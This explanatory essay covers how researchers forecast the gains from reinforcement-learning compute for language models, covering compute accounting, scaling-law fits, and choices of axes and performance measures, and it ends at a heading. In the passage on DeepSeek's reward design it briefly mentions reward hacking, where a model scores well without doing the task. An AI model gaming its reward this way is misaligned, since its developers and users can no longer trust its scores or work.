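# Forecasting returns to reinforcement-learning compute without a known functional form

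## What reinforcement-learning compute buys, and why no law fixes the curve

A large language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers are rapidly increasing the computation they spend on RL. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cite a more than tenfold increase between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3.

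Anyone deciding on the next tenfold increase in RL compute wants to know how much it will improve the model. The usual method is to fit a curve to the results so far and extend it. For pretraining, researchers broadly agree on the functional form, meaning the type of equation to fit, and have some record of how far it extrapolates. They have neither an agreed form nor such a record for RL.

### One training step

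Most of the public evidence concerns reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. For example, one problem on the model card of *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, an open model trained this way, is to find the sum of all positive integers below 100 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 6 and remainder 4 when divided by 7. The model writes sixteen solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program then extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the correct one, 92. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a similar grader for its maths tests. The grader ignores the model's reasoning, reads only the answer in a marked box, interprets it with an algebra package and checks whether it equals the correct answer.

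Suppose four of the sixteen solutions are right. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, weights each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. If all sixteen solutions are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, though it has still used the full amount of compute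 to generate it.

In practice, each training step handles many problems at once. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per step and sixteen responses per problem, of up to 16,384 tokens each. Over 200 steps, that comes to about 1.6 million responses.

To see what the updates had changed, they also collected responses to 240 questions from one model, sixteen per question before RL and sixteen after, and used a language model to sort them by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's responses used three methods; after RL, all sixteen used one of those three, a binary search. Yet about 13% of the responses after RL used a method absent from the original model's sixteen responses to the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the original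 model could never have produced those methods. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar mixture in small models trained on chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent. So a good part of the benefit of RL compute is that the model becomes more likely to choose a working method on its first try. The usual measure of this is the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of single attempts that succeed.

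### Counting the compute and reading the chart

RL compute is everything this loop consumes, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in hours of processor time (GPU-hours). Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write it as a sum:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

The search term covers the compute used to generate attempts, called rollouts. The learning term covers updating the model, and the reward term covers checking the attempts. A rule-based check takes almost no compute, but some developers use a second neural network to grade the reasoning line by line, and that network's compute also counts toward the total.

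Rollouts tend to take up most of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. Their own measurements, on shorter responses, gave 49%, rising to 58% with longer chains of reasoning. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The rollouts' share of time can differ from their share of arithmetic, because a model generates tokens one after another and its speed is often limited by how fast memory can deliver its weights to the processor. Two runs with equal FLOP may therefore differ in GPU-hours, so a forecast has to state which unit it uses.

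Even a correct compute total doesn't show how the compute was divided. At matched totals, Wilhelm and Kao found that a 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward with about 72% of the compute in updates when the rewards were rule-based, and with about 44% when a second network did the grading. Their accounting is more convincing than any particular split, because the best runs under the different reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 maths questions, and chance alone could move such a score by about two points.

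Charts of RL results usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is the same as from 10,000 to 100,000. One reason is that gains come early. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that the first part of training contributed a disproportionate share of the final improvement. On an ordinary axis, a run like that seems to improve sharply and then almost stop, while on a logarithmic axis it can seem to improve steadily.

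The return to compute is the improvement in a chosen performance measure when compute is multiplied by a given factor. If each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points to the pass rate, a model at 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours reaches 50% at 10,000 and 60% at 100,000. The two gains look alike on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, but the first takes 9,000 additional GPU-hours and the second takes 90,000.

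### The law that pretraining has

In pretraining the measure is the loss, roughly how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Plotted against compute C, the loss L follows a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + k/C^a

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant k sets the size of the excess over that floor, and a sets how fast the excess shrinks as compute grows. If a = 0.1, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 0.79, and halving the excess takes 1,024 (2^10) times the compute.

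Nobody has derived this equation and the values of its constants from first principles. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show how a power law can arise in simplified models. For instance, if the patterns in text become both rarer and less important at steady rates, the error from patterns absent from the training data falls as a power of the amount of data. That makes the form plausible, but finding E, k and a for an actual family of models still requires training some of them and fitting the equation to the results. Zhao and Ren also stress that the power law describes a middle range, between an early plateau and the floor, and that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the floor and the slope. Early work also contained errors. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised growing the model faster than its training data, but two years later Hoffmann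 and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same pace.

The pretraining law has a record of successful prediction. In 2026 Marin, an open model-building project, published a suite of models called Delphi, trained with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The team fitted a curve to the smaller models and registered its forecast for the largest in advance. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's card for one model in the suite, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. Will Held and the Marin community describe the method in the post "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit".

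The 0.2% error makes the fit look slightly better than it is, because it is a share of the whole loss, including the floor. If the loss were 2.0 and the floor 1.6, an error of 0.2% would be 1% of the part that compute can still reduce, which is still very good. This accuracy also depends on having a wide range of small runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about continued training of these models, lets the reader remove the largest small runs from a fit. The predictions for bigger models then get worse, and if the reader removes more runs, the fit fails.

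### Why reinforcement learning has no equivalent

The largest Delphi model later went through RLVR, and over 160 steps its reward on hard competition problems rose from about 4% to about 29%. This worked only after a change to the training recipe, because the reward signal collapsed when the setting for randomness in the model's sampling was above about 0.5, and the standard setting was 1.0. The smooth pretraining curve showed no sign of this problem.

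The biggest difference from pretraining is that in RL the model generates its own training data, which change with every update, while a pretraining corpus stays fixed. At a pass rate of 4% on every problem, 72% of groups of eight attempts (the group size in the Delphi run) would contain no success and so provide no learning signal. As the model improves, more groups become informative, but once it solves a problem every time, groups for that problem stop providing a signal too. The amount learned per FLOP therefore changes throughout the run. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) attributes the practice of using much smaller batches in RL than in supervised training to the same instability in the data.

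In game-playing agents, the better network size can change more than once as compute increases. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks (not language models) on the survival game Craftax. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. They conjecture that the agents were giving up fighting for a more rewarding skill, finding the way into a dungeon. Swapping skills needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network would have had a temporary advantage because it sees more of the game for the same compute. The agents' records of success at the two skills fit this explanation.

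Developers also choose what the reward measures, whereas pretraining loss has a fixed meaning in information theory. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek changed the reward between stages of training R1. In the reasoning stage, DeepSeek used rules to score accuracy, format and consistency of language. It avoided neural graders for fear of reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. A later stage added learned scores for helpfulness and safety. "Reward" on the vertical axis therefore means something different in each stage, so there is little reason to expect one curve to fit both.

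A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a trend that is straight on a logarithmic compute axis must eventually bend. A model at 60% that gains ten points with each tenfold increase in compute would reach 100% after four more such increases. Pretraining loss also has a bound, the floor E, but pretraining runs span enough scales to estimate it. Most RL runs are too short for that. Shen and colleagues gave up on estimating a ceiling for their chess models because the runs covered only the early, unsaturated part of the curve, and fitted a straight line instead. Noise makes the bend even harder to see, which is why Zheng and colleagues repeated each configuration ten times when they compared network sizes, though few can afford that many runs with a large language model.

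Training recipes also keep changing. Gholipour and colleagues found 86 works since January 2024 just on making rollouts use less compute or provide more information. Each such improvement changes how much performance improves per FLOP, so last year's curve may describe a method that nobody uses any more. Khatri and colleagues add that a method that leads at small compute budgets can fall behind at large ones.

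Cheng and colleagues model RL as a shift of probability towards valid strategies and prove that two rival curves, a straight line in log compute and an S-curve with a ceiling, both approximate the result closely over a limited range. The proof covers a single training problem and uses elapsed training time as a stand-in for compute. Even without these limitations, it would not show which curve to trust beyond that range. When Cheng and colleagues extended real runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting, far short of 300 times, predictions held up well in mathematics and less well in coding and planning.

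Returns to RL compute can still follow a regular pattern in particular settings. In each of two games, Zheng and colleagues fitted a line to their agents' relative playing strength and used it to predict strength at ten times the compute, with an error of about 6% in win rates. But they doubt that a single law covers all RL environments, and the Craftax reversal supports that doubt.

### Who needs the forecast

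Developers need a forecast of the returns to RL compute before they start a large run. According to Zheng and colleagues, they must work out what performance to expect, how to divide the budget and which training settings to use. The best division can change as the budget grows. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues compared, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. A developer who kept the split from a small project would have given RL too little compute in a larger one.

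Errors in the slope can greatly change the estimate of how much compute is needed, because the slope enters as an exponent. A developer who needs 20 more points and expects ten per tenfold increase in RL compute will plan for 100 times the compute. If the true return is five points, the same gain takes 10,000 times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that starting point, the planned run would use nearly four times the pretraining compute, but reaching the target would take 375 times. A developer who underestimates the return stops early and leaves a competitor gains that require little compute.

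Outside forecasters seldom see a laboratory's training logs and often have to read points off published charts, such as the one OpenAI released for o1. Yet investors plan around their estimates of when a given skill will arrive, and governments depend on them when they schedule safety tests or tie legal duties to the compute used in training. If governments overestimate the returns to RL, developers bear the cost of complying with rules written for abilities that have not appeared, while if they underestimate the returns, a model can acquire a dangerous skill between scheduled tests.

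## One run, many runs, or successive models: what is being extrapolated

A chart of performance against RL compute can show one training run as it proceeds, separate runs of different sizes, or a developer's successive model releases. All three can look like the same rising line on a logarithmic axis, but different things stay fixed in each case, so each supports a different forecast.

### Three lines that look alike

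Only the duration of training changes along the learning curve of a single run. The starting model, the problems and the recipe stay the same, and each point is a later saved copy (a checkpoint) of the same model. Khatri and colleagues fit S-curves to RL learning curves of this kind. Extending such a curve helps a developer decide whether to let the run continue, but it doesn't show what a larger model would gain. It doesn't even show what the same model would have gained from a run planned for the larger budget from the start, because settings that suit a short run can be poor for a long one.

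A scaling law relates separate runs. The experimenter varies something such as model size or the amount of pretraining, keeps everything else fixed or changes it by a stated rule, and takes a final score or a fitted slope from each run. The Delphi project fitted a pretraining law of this kind to predict a run that nobody had started. Such a law covers only runs that follow the same rule. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for game-playing agents each follow a power law in compute. A large run that keeps a small run's settings would therefore perform worse than a law fitted to the best runs would predict.

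Between releases, a developer may change the pretrained model, the training problems, the algorithm and the length of the answers, as well as the RL compute. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord infers a trend from OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Such a trend is a reasonable guide to the next release if all those changes continue at the same pace, but it doesn't isolate the return to RL compute.

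Suppose that scores rise by ten points between two releases while RL compute rises tenfold. If the newer recipe also gets three times as much out of each unit of compute, the gain came from the equivalent of a thirtyfold increase. A tenfold increase alone would add only about 6.8 points, so attributing all ten to it overstates the return to compute. The research organisation Epoch AI judges in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that RL has probably become substantially more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, and that the data on its scaling are thin. Forecasting the next release from the last one's learning curve errs in the opposite direction, because it leaves out improvements in the recipe.

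### From small models to a larger one

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to forecast both the rest of a run and the behaviour of a larger model. They applied RL to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The training set held more than 50,000 maths problems, in order of increasing difficulty. They ran each configuration three times and scored the models on 500 problems that they had kept out of training. Their measure is the failure rate L, which is one minus the pass rate, and they fit it with

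log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

C is compute and N is the number of parameters. For a fixed model size, the equation gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. E(N) sets the height of the line and is unrelated to the floor E in the pretraining law. The slope k(N), which Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency, rises with model size but levels off towards a limit, K_max. N₀ is the model size at which k(N) is half of K_max.

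One of their fits to the base models (those without prior instruction training) gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. Ten times the compute then multiplies the failure rate by 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.80 for the 32-billion one and 0.77 for the 72-billion one. If the largest model fails on half the problems, it would fail on about 38% after a tenfold increase. Under this formula, the factor cannot fall below 0.73 at any model size. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore already has most of the improvement in slope that size can provide, although larger models still start with a lower failure rate.

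For the first kind of forecast, Tan and colleagues fitted the line to the early steps of a run and extended it over the rest. The predictions closely matched the actual results. In one version of this test, they fitted an S-shaped formula instead of the straight line to the first 30% of the steps and extrapolated a little more than threefold, or about half an order of magnitude. This formula also fitted well. They show that k(N) can be read as approximating the steepest slope of such an S-curve. If the S-curve is the better description, extending the straight line much further would overestimate the gains.

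For the second kind, they fitted k(N) to the models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared the result with the 72-billion model. The prediction was again close, but the target was only 2.25 times the size of the largest model in the fit. The formula also predicts only the slope of the new line, and they give no corresponding formula for its height, E(N). When they repeated the exercise with the S-shaped formula, they set two of its constants from the 72-billion model's own results, which makes that test weaker.

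The limit K_max is also less certain than the levelling off itself. For the instruction-trained models, fitting the early steps gave K_max = 0.128 and N₀ = 17.3 billion, while fitting the smaller models gave 0.144 and 28.3 billion. Both pairs give a slope of 0.103 at 72 billion parameters, but for a model ten times larger they give 0.125 and 0.139.

Tan and colleagues report that their formula explains more than 99% of the variance (R² > 0.99) in every fit. A formula can do this without getting the shape of any one learning curve quite right, because each fit covers a whole family of models and much of the variance is the difference between sizes. After training, the base models' pass rates ranged from 7% for the smallest to 61% for the largest.

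The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but with a K_max about 30% lower than for the comparable Qwen models. A developer with a new family of models could reuse the equation but would need new runs to estimate its constants. The gains were also specific to mathematics. Performance on programming and science questions hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse on a set of logic puzzles, so the line fitted to the maths results would not have predicted performance on them.

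### From pretraining loss to performance after RL

Tan and colleagues used existing pretrained models. Shen and colleagues varied the pretraining as well, which is practical in chess because small models can already solve some puzzles. They pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The analysis covers 36 runs on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining.

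They first fitted a straight line to each run's pass rate against the logarithm of RL compute, using puzzles of intermediate difficulty. This gave them two numbers per run: the height of the line at a reference amount of compute, and its slope. They then asked whether anything known before RL began could predict these numbers. The combined law is

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

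R is the pass rate after RL. The first term depends only on L_pt, the model's loss at the end of pretraining. The slope g depends on the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, on the number of parameters N. C_ref is the reference amount of RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicted the height of the fitted line very well. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 at a reference compute of 10^16 FLOP and −0.99 at 10^20. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher pass rate after RL. Some of these heights are extrapolations, though. The longest run of a 20-million-parameter model would have used less than 10^19 FLOP even if every answer had filled the permitted length, so its height at 10^20 comes from extending the fitted line to more than ten times the compute that the run used.

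The slope was harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84, so models that had seen more games tended to improve faster under RL, but with a lot of scatter.

To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the missing learning curve. When they supplied the measured pretraining loss, the typical error was about one percentage point. When they had to predict the loss too, as someone planning a new model would, it was about 1.9 points. When they left out a whole model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest, the case most like a real forecast.

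These errors are small compared with the differences between runs, but many runs improved only slightly. With a predicted pretraining loss, the median R² within a run was −0.86. A negative R² means that the run's own average would have fit its results better than the predicted curve did. Shen and colleagues reply that R² is unstable when a curve is nearly flat, and that absolute error is more informative. They are right if the aim is to predict how good the model will be. But someone deciding whether to buy more RL compute needs to know the gain within the run, which the law predicts much less reliably.

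Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models. The ceiling is the pass rate that a fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Across ten runs, the estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. These models had the same size and RL recipe, so even a perfect fit to one would have given a badly wrong ceiling for another.

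It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and the largest model in the fitted runs has 680 million parameters. Shen and colleagues also tested a language model with 1 billion parameters, and again found that lower pretraining loss went with higher pass rates after RL, and more pretraining with steeper improvement. They used 14 checkpoints trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. This supports the general relation, but they warn against applying the numbers from chess to language models.

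### Dividing a fixed budget

A law across runs also needs a rule for how to spend each budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three open language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measure compute by the number of attempts the model generates:

C = B_p · n · M

With B_p = 32 problems in each training step and n = 8 attempts at each problem, a budget of 1,048,576 attempts lasts for M = 4,096 steps. With n = 512, it lasts for only 64 steps, but each update uses much better information about which solutions work.

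They trained with many combinations, fitted an S-curve to the results for each value of n, and traced the highest curve at each budget. Small values of n were best at small budgets. Those runs improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more attempts per problem kept improving, so the best n rose with the budget. On problems that the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best n stopped rising at 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further gain. It stopped earlier on hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time. In very large groups, most attempts on the hard set went to problems that the model still could not solve.

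A single learning curve is a poor basis for forecasting what a larger compute budget can achieve. A run with 8 attempts per problem may fit an S-curve well and appear to approach a ceiling. A developer who took that ceiling for the model's limit would give up too early, since the same model could go higher with more attempts per problem. The curve that matters for a budget decision joins the best results from many runs at each compute budget, and no single run needs to follow it.

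The number of attempts per problem, n, mattered more than the number of problems per step. On the easier set, varying n changed the final score by up to 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for the number of problems. On the hard set the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, and the best division of compute followed a less regular pattern. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger groups of attempts to interference, where learning one problem makes the model worse at another. More steps should in theory help more than more attempts when there is only one problem, but when there are many, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly.

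Their method is slightly biased towards optimism. To find the best results at each budget, they kept only checkpoints that set a new record, by as little as half a percentage point. The score came from four attempts at each of 300 problems, and chance can move such a score by more than a point, so some records are probably due to luck. This could shift the budget at which one group size overtakes another, but it is unlikely to explain a change in the best group size from 8 to several hundred.

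The stopping point also depends on the data. Performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem with 6,000 training problems, but with 500 problems the best value was 256, and more attempts led to overfitting, where a model improves on its training problems but gets worse on new ones. In all three models, the best n rose and then leveled off, but developers have to measure the specific values on their own model and problems.

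### The horizontal axis

The studies so far put different quantities on the horizontal axis. Tan et al. and Shen et al. use FLOP; Cheng, Xie et al. use attempts; and many published charts use training steps. On a logarithmic axis, switching between these units changes the curve's slope if the conversion factor grows during training. A constant factor only shifts the curve sideways.

The two FLOP counts differ only by a constant factor. Tan and colleagues count 6 operations per parameter for every token, which covers the update to the model. Shen and colleagues count 10, adding 2 for generating the token and 2 for running a reference copy of the original model, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far from it. For the same run, the second count is 1.67 times the first, which shifts the curve by about a fifth of an order of magnitude. The shift doesn't change the slope within either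 study, but it matters when both are plotted on one chart.

Steps are different, because the compute in a step depends on how long the answers are, and RL often makes answers longer. Suppose that length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so that the average answer at step 2,000 is twice as long as at step 1,000. If each token costs the same, the total compute after S steps is proportional to

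1 + 2 + 3 + … + S ≈ S²/2

If response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A pass rate that rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in steps therefore rises by five points for every tenfold increase in compute. Someone who applied the ten-point slope to compute would predict a gain of 20 points from a hundredfold increase, but the actual gain would be ten. More generally, if length grows as the q-th power of the number of steps, the slope against log compute is the slope against log steps divided by 1 + q.

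DeepSeek's R1-Zero came fairly close to this pattern. Its average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. The effect sets in gradually because the answers did not start from zero length. Going from step 80 to step 800 multiplies total compute by about 17, and going from step 800 to step 8,000 multiplies it by about 51. A model that gained a steady ten points per tenfold increase in steps would therefore gain about 8.1 points per tenfold increase in compute over the first stretch and 5.8 over the second. Plotted against compute, its scores would seem to approach a ceiling, even though its gain per tenfold increase in steps had not changed. If answers then reached a length limit, compute per step would stop growing and the slope would gradually recover.

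Tan and colleagues assume that the number of tokens per problem stays constant in their runs. They prove that, under this assumption, the slope is the same against compute as against the number of training problems processed. When they fit the early steps, their estimate of K_max for the base models is 0.135 on both axes. The assumption is plausible when answers are limited to 4,096 tokens, as they were here, but it would be risky for a run in which answers can grow much longer.

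The unit can also change which model looks better. Tan and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model learned faster than the 32-billion one when measured by the number of problems processed, but the smaller model was ahead at first when measured by FLOP, because each of its steps used less than half as much compute.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues plan in attempts because the token count can't be known exactly before a run. When they redid the analysis in tokens, the general pattern stayed the same, but the best n rose less steeply with compute because models trained with the largest budgets tended to write longer answers.

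GPU-hours are closest to what a developer pays for, but they also depend on the hardware and software, so Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP. They report that 2,000 RL steps for their 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, each chip would have averaged about 10^13 useful operations per second, or about 1% of its peak. Larger models usually use more of a chip's capacity, so a law fitted across model sizes can have different slopes in FLOP and GPU-hours.

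## How the choice of performance measure shapes the curve

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one. In a hypothetical run, each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies a model's odds of solving a typical problem by four. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a pass rate of 80% means odds of 4. The table describes this run in four ways.

| RL compute (relative) | Pass rate | Log-odds | Ten problems in a row all correct | Pass rate of at least 90%? |
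|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0% | no |
| 10 | 5.9% | −2.8 | 0% | no |
| 100 | 20% | −1.4 | 0% | no |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0.1% | no |
| 10,000 | 80% | 1.4 | 11% | no |
| 100,000 | 94% | 2.8 | 55% | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 4.2 | 86% | yes |

On a logarithmic compute axis, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise in a straight line and the pass rate follows an S-curve. The ten-in-a-row score stays near zero for three orders of magnitude and then rises sharply, while the yes-or-no measure jumps once. Someone who stopped at 1,000 units of compute would see steady progress in the log-odds, accelerating progress in the pass rate and almost none in the other two measures.

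*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that results on a yes-or-no benchmark, which records only whether an underlying score exceeds a threshold, can jump even when the score does not. This accounts for some reports of abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points to others that also appear suddenly in continuous measures.

### Rewards with arbitrary prices

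Researchers who train game-playing agents usually report the mean return, the total reward per game averaged over many games. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the shooting game StarPilot as an example where this measure makes the learning curves uneven. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some ability to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20.

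Even the top of the scale is a convention. StarPilot has no obvious practical maximum, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 8 billion steps. They judged its play close to optimal and used its score as the maximum, which was 35 points on the hard setting and 64 on the easy one.

The survival game Craftax shows how much the designers' choice of scoring matters. It has nine floors and 65 achievements, such as crafting a tool or defeating a particular enemy. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers first gave 1 point for each achievement. Agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly, so they learned to stay out. The designers then sorted the achievements into four grades worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points. One achievement of the highest grade now raises the return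 as much as eight basic ones, regardless of how much compute each takes to learn.

### Pass rates and log-odds

A pass rate has a fixed meaning, but the same change in log-odds moves it less near 0% and 100%. For a pass rate p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small rise in log-odds raises p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. A rise of 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points at 50%, 0.5 at 95% and 0.1 at 1%.

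A gain from 20% to 50% is 30 points, while one from 80% to 95% is only 15. In log-odds, the second gain is slightly larger (1.56 against 1.39), because it multiplies the odds by 4.75 (from 4 to 19) and the first multiplies them by 4 (from 0.25 to 1). In the imaginary run, the first gain takes a tenfold increase in compute and the second about a 13-fold increase. The run's pass rates of 20%, 50% and 80% also lie exactly on a straight line against log compute, but the next point on that line would be 110%.

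Log-odds are only one way to transform the pass rate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the negative logarithm of the pass rate and fits it with a power law in pretraining compute. On that scale the first gain is 0.92 and the second is 0.17. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, discuss "nines of reliability", which count how many times the failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten. On that scale the gains are 0.20 and 0.60. Log-odds behave like the logarithm of the pass rate near zero and like the nines near 100%, so they are a reasonable default for a run that covers both ranges.

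The transformation has several weaknesses:

- It assumes that the score can run from 0 to 100%. On a test with four answer options, guessing alone gives 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) corrects for a guessing rate c by using ln((p − c)/(1 − p)) instead, so a score of 40% on such a test counts the same as 20% on a test without options. A limit at the top causes similar trouble. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, the log-odds level off at about 2.2 however good the model becomes.
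- It magnifies noise near the ends. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 0.09 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.32 at 98%.
- It treats the test as one typical problem. If a model solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is 50%, but a rise of 0.1 in the log-odds of every problem adds only 0.1 points to that average, not 2.5. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of difficulties, which, as Fogelson and colleagues note, benchmark designers seldom choose deliberately.

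A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in the pass rate with a ceiling of 100%. Khatri and colleagues instead fit an S-curve directly to the pass rate and estimate its ceiling from the data.

Learning itself also slows when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, and stretching the scale cannot remove that slowdown. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derive it in *Ray Interference* for a minimal task in which the agent has to choose the right action. With a basic RL algorithm, the size of the update, and therefore the rate at which the log-odds rise, is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is the probability of success. At a 1% success rate, the log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly than at 50%. (Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, would cut this to about five times.) In supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer every time, the factor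 is 1 − J, so a low success rate does not slow learning.

The right scale depends partly on what the user values. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch, while the other wants the longest task the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate. If a task consists of independent steps with a 1% chance of error each, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but success per step rises by less than one point, from 99% to 99.9%, so the first engineer would say that progress has nearly stopped.

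Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the performance gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero on any bounded measure that never falls with compute, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. The gap lasts on most unbounded measures. A forecast of vanishing returns to compute may therefore reflect only the choice of a bounded score.

### Compute as the measure of performance

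To handle the uneven returns of games like StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same mean return. If an agent averages 12 points after 3 × 10^15 FLOP of training, but a network of the best size needs only 10^15, both have an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP. A stretch of easy points no longer distorts the curve, because earning them takes little compute and so adds little to intrinsic performance.

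On this measure, the best result at each budget lies on a straight line by definition. What remains to be found is how model size and experience contribute. Hilton and colleagues fitted

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters, E the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants. The formula fitted three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, once they had left out the start of training. It implies that the best model size grows as a power of compute, with exponents between about 0.4 and 0.8.

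Intrinsic performance cannot forecast how well an agent will play. By definition, ten times the compute, spent optimally, gives ten times the intrinsic performance, but converting that into points requires an agent that has already scored them. The method is still useful within the range of scores already reached. Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would match their largest StarPilot model's final score after about half as many interactions. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) takes a related approach for value-based algorithms, fixing a level of performance and predicting the data and compute needed to reach it.

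To forecast performance beyond that range, Hilton and colleagues needed a score that rises smoothly with compute, and two of their games provided one. In CoinRun the agent either collects a coin or fails, and the odds of failure fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in the easy mode and 0.48 in the hard one. At the easy-mode exponent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would reach 91% with ten times the compute and 96% with a hundred times. They discarded results from early in training, when the agent succeeded less than two-thirds of the time, so the evidence covers only success rates above that level.

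For Dota 2, a rating based on wins and losses followed the expected law except at the highest levels. The exception may reflect a ceiling, but there was too little data at the top to choose between the two formulas tried for it.

### Ratings from board games

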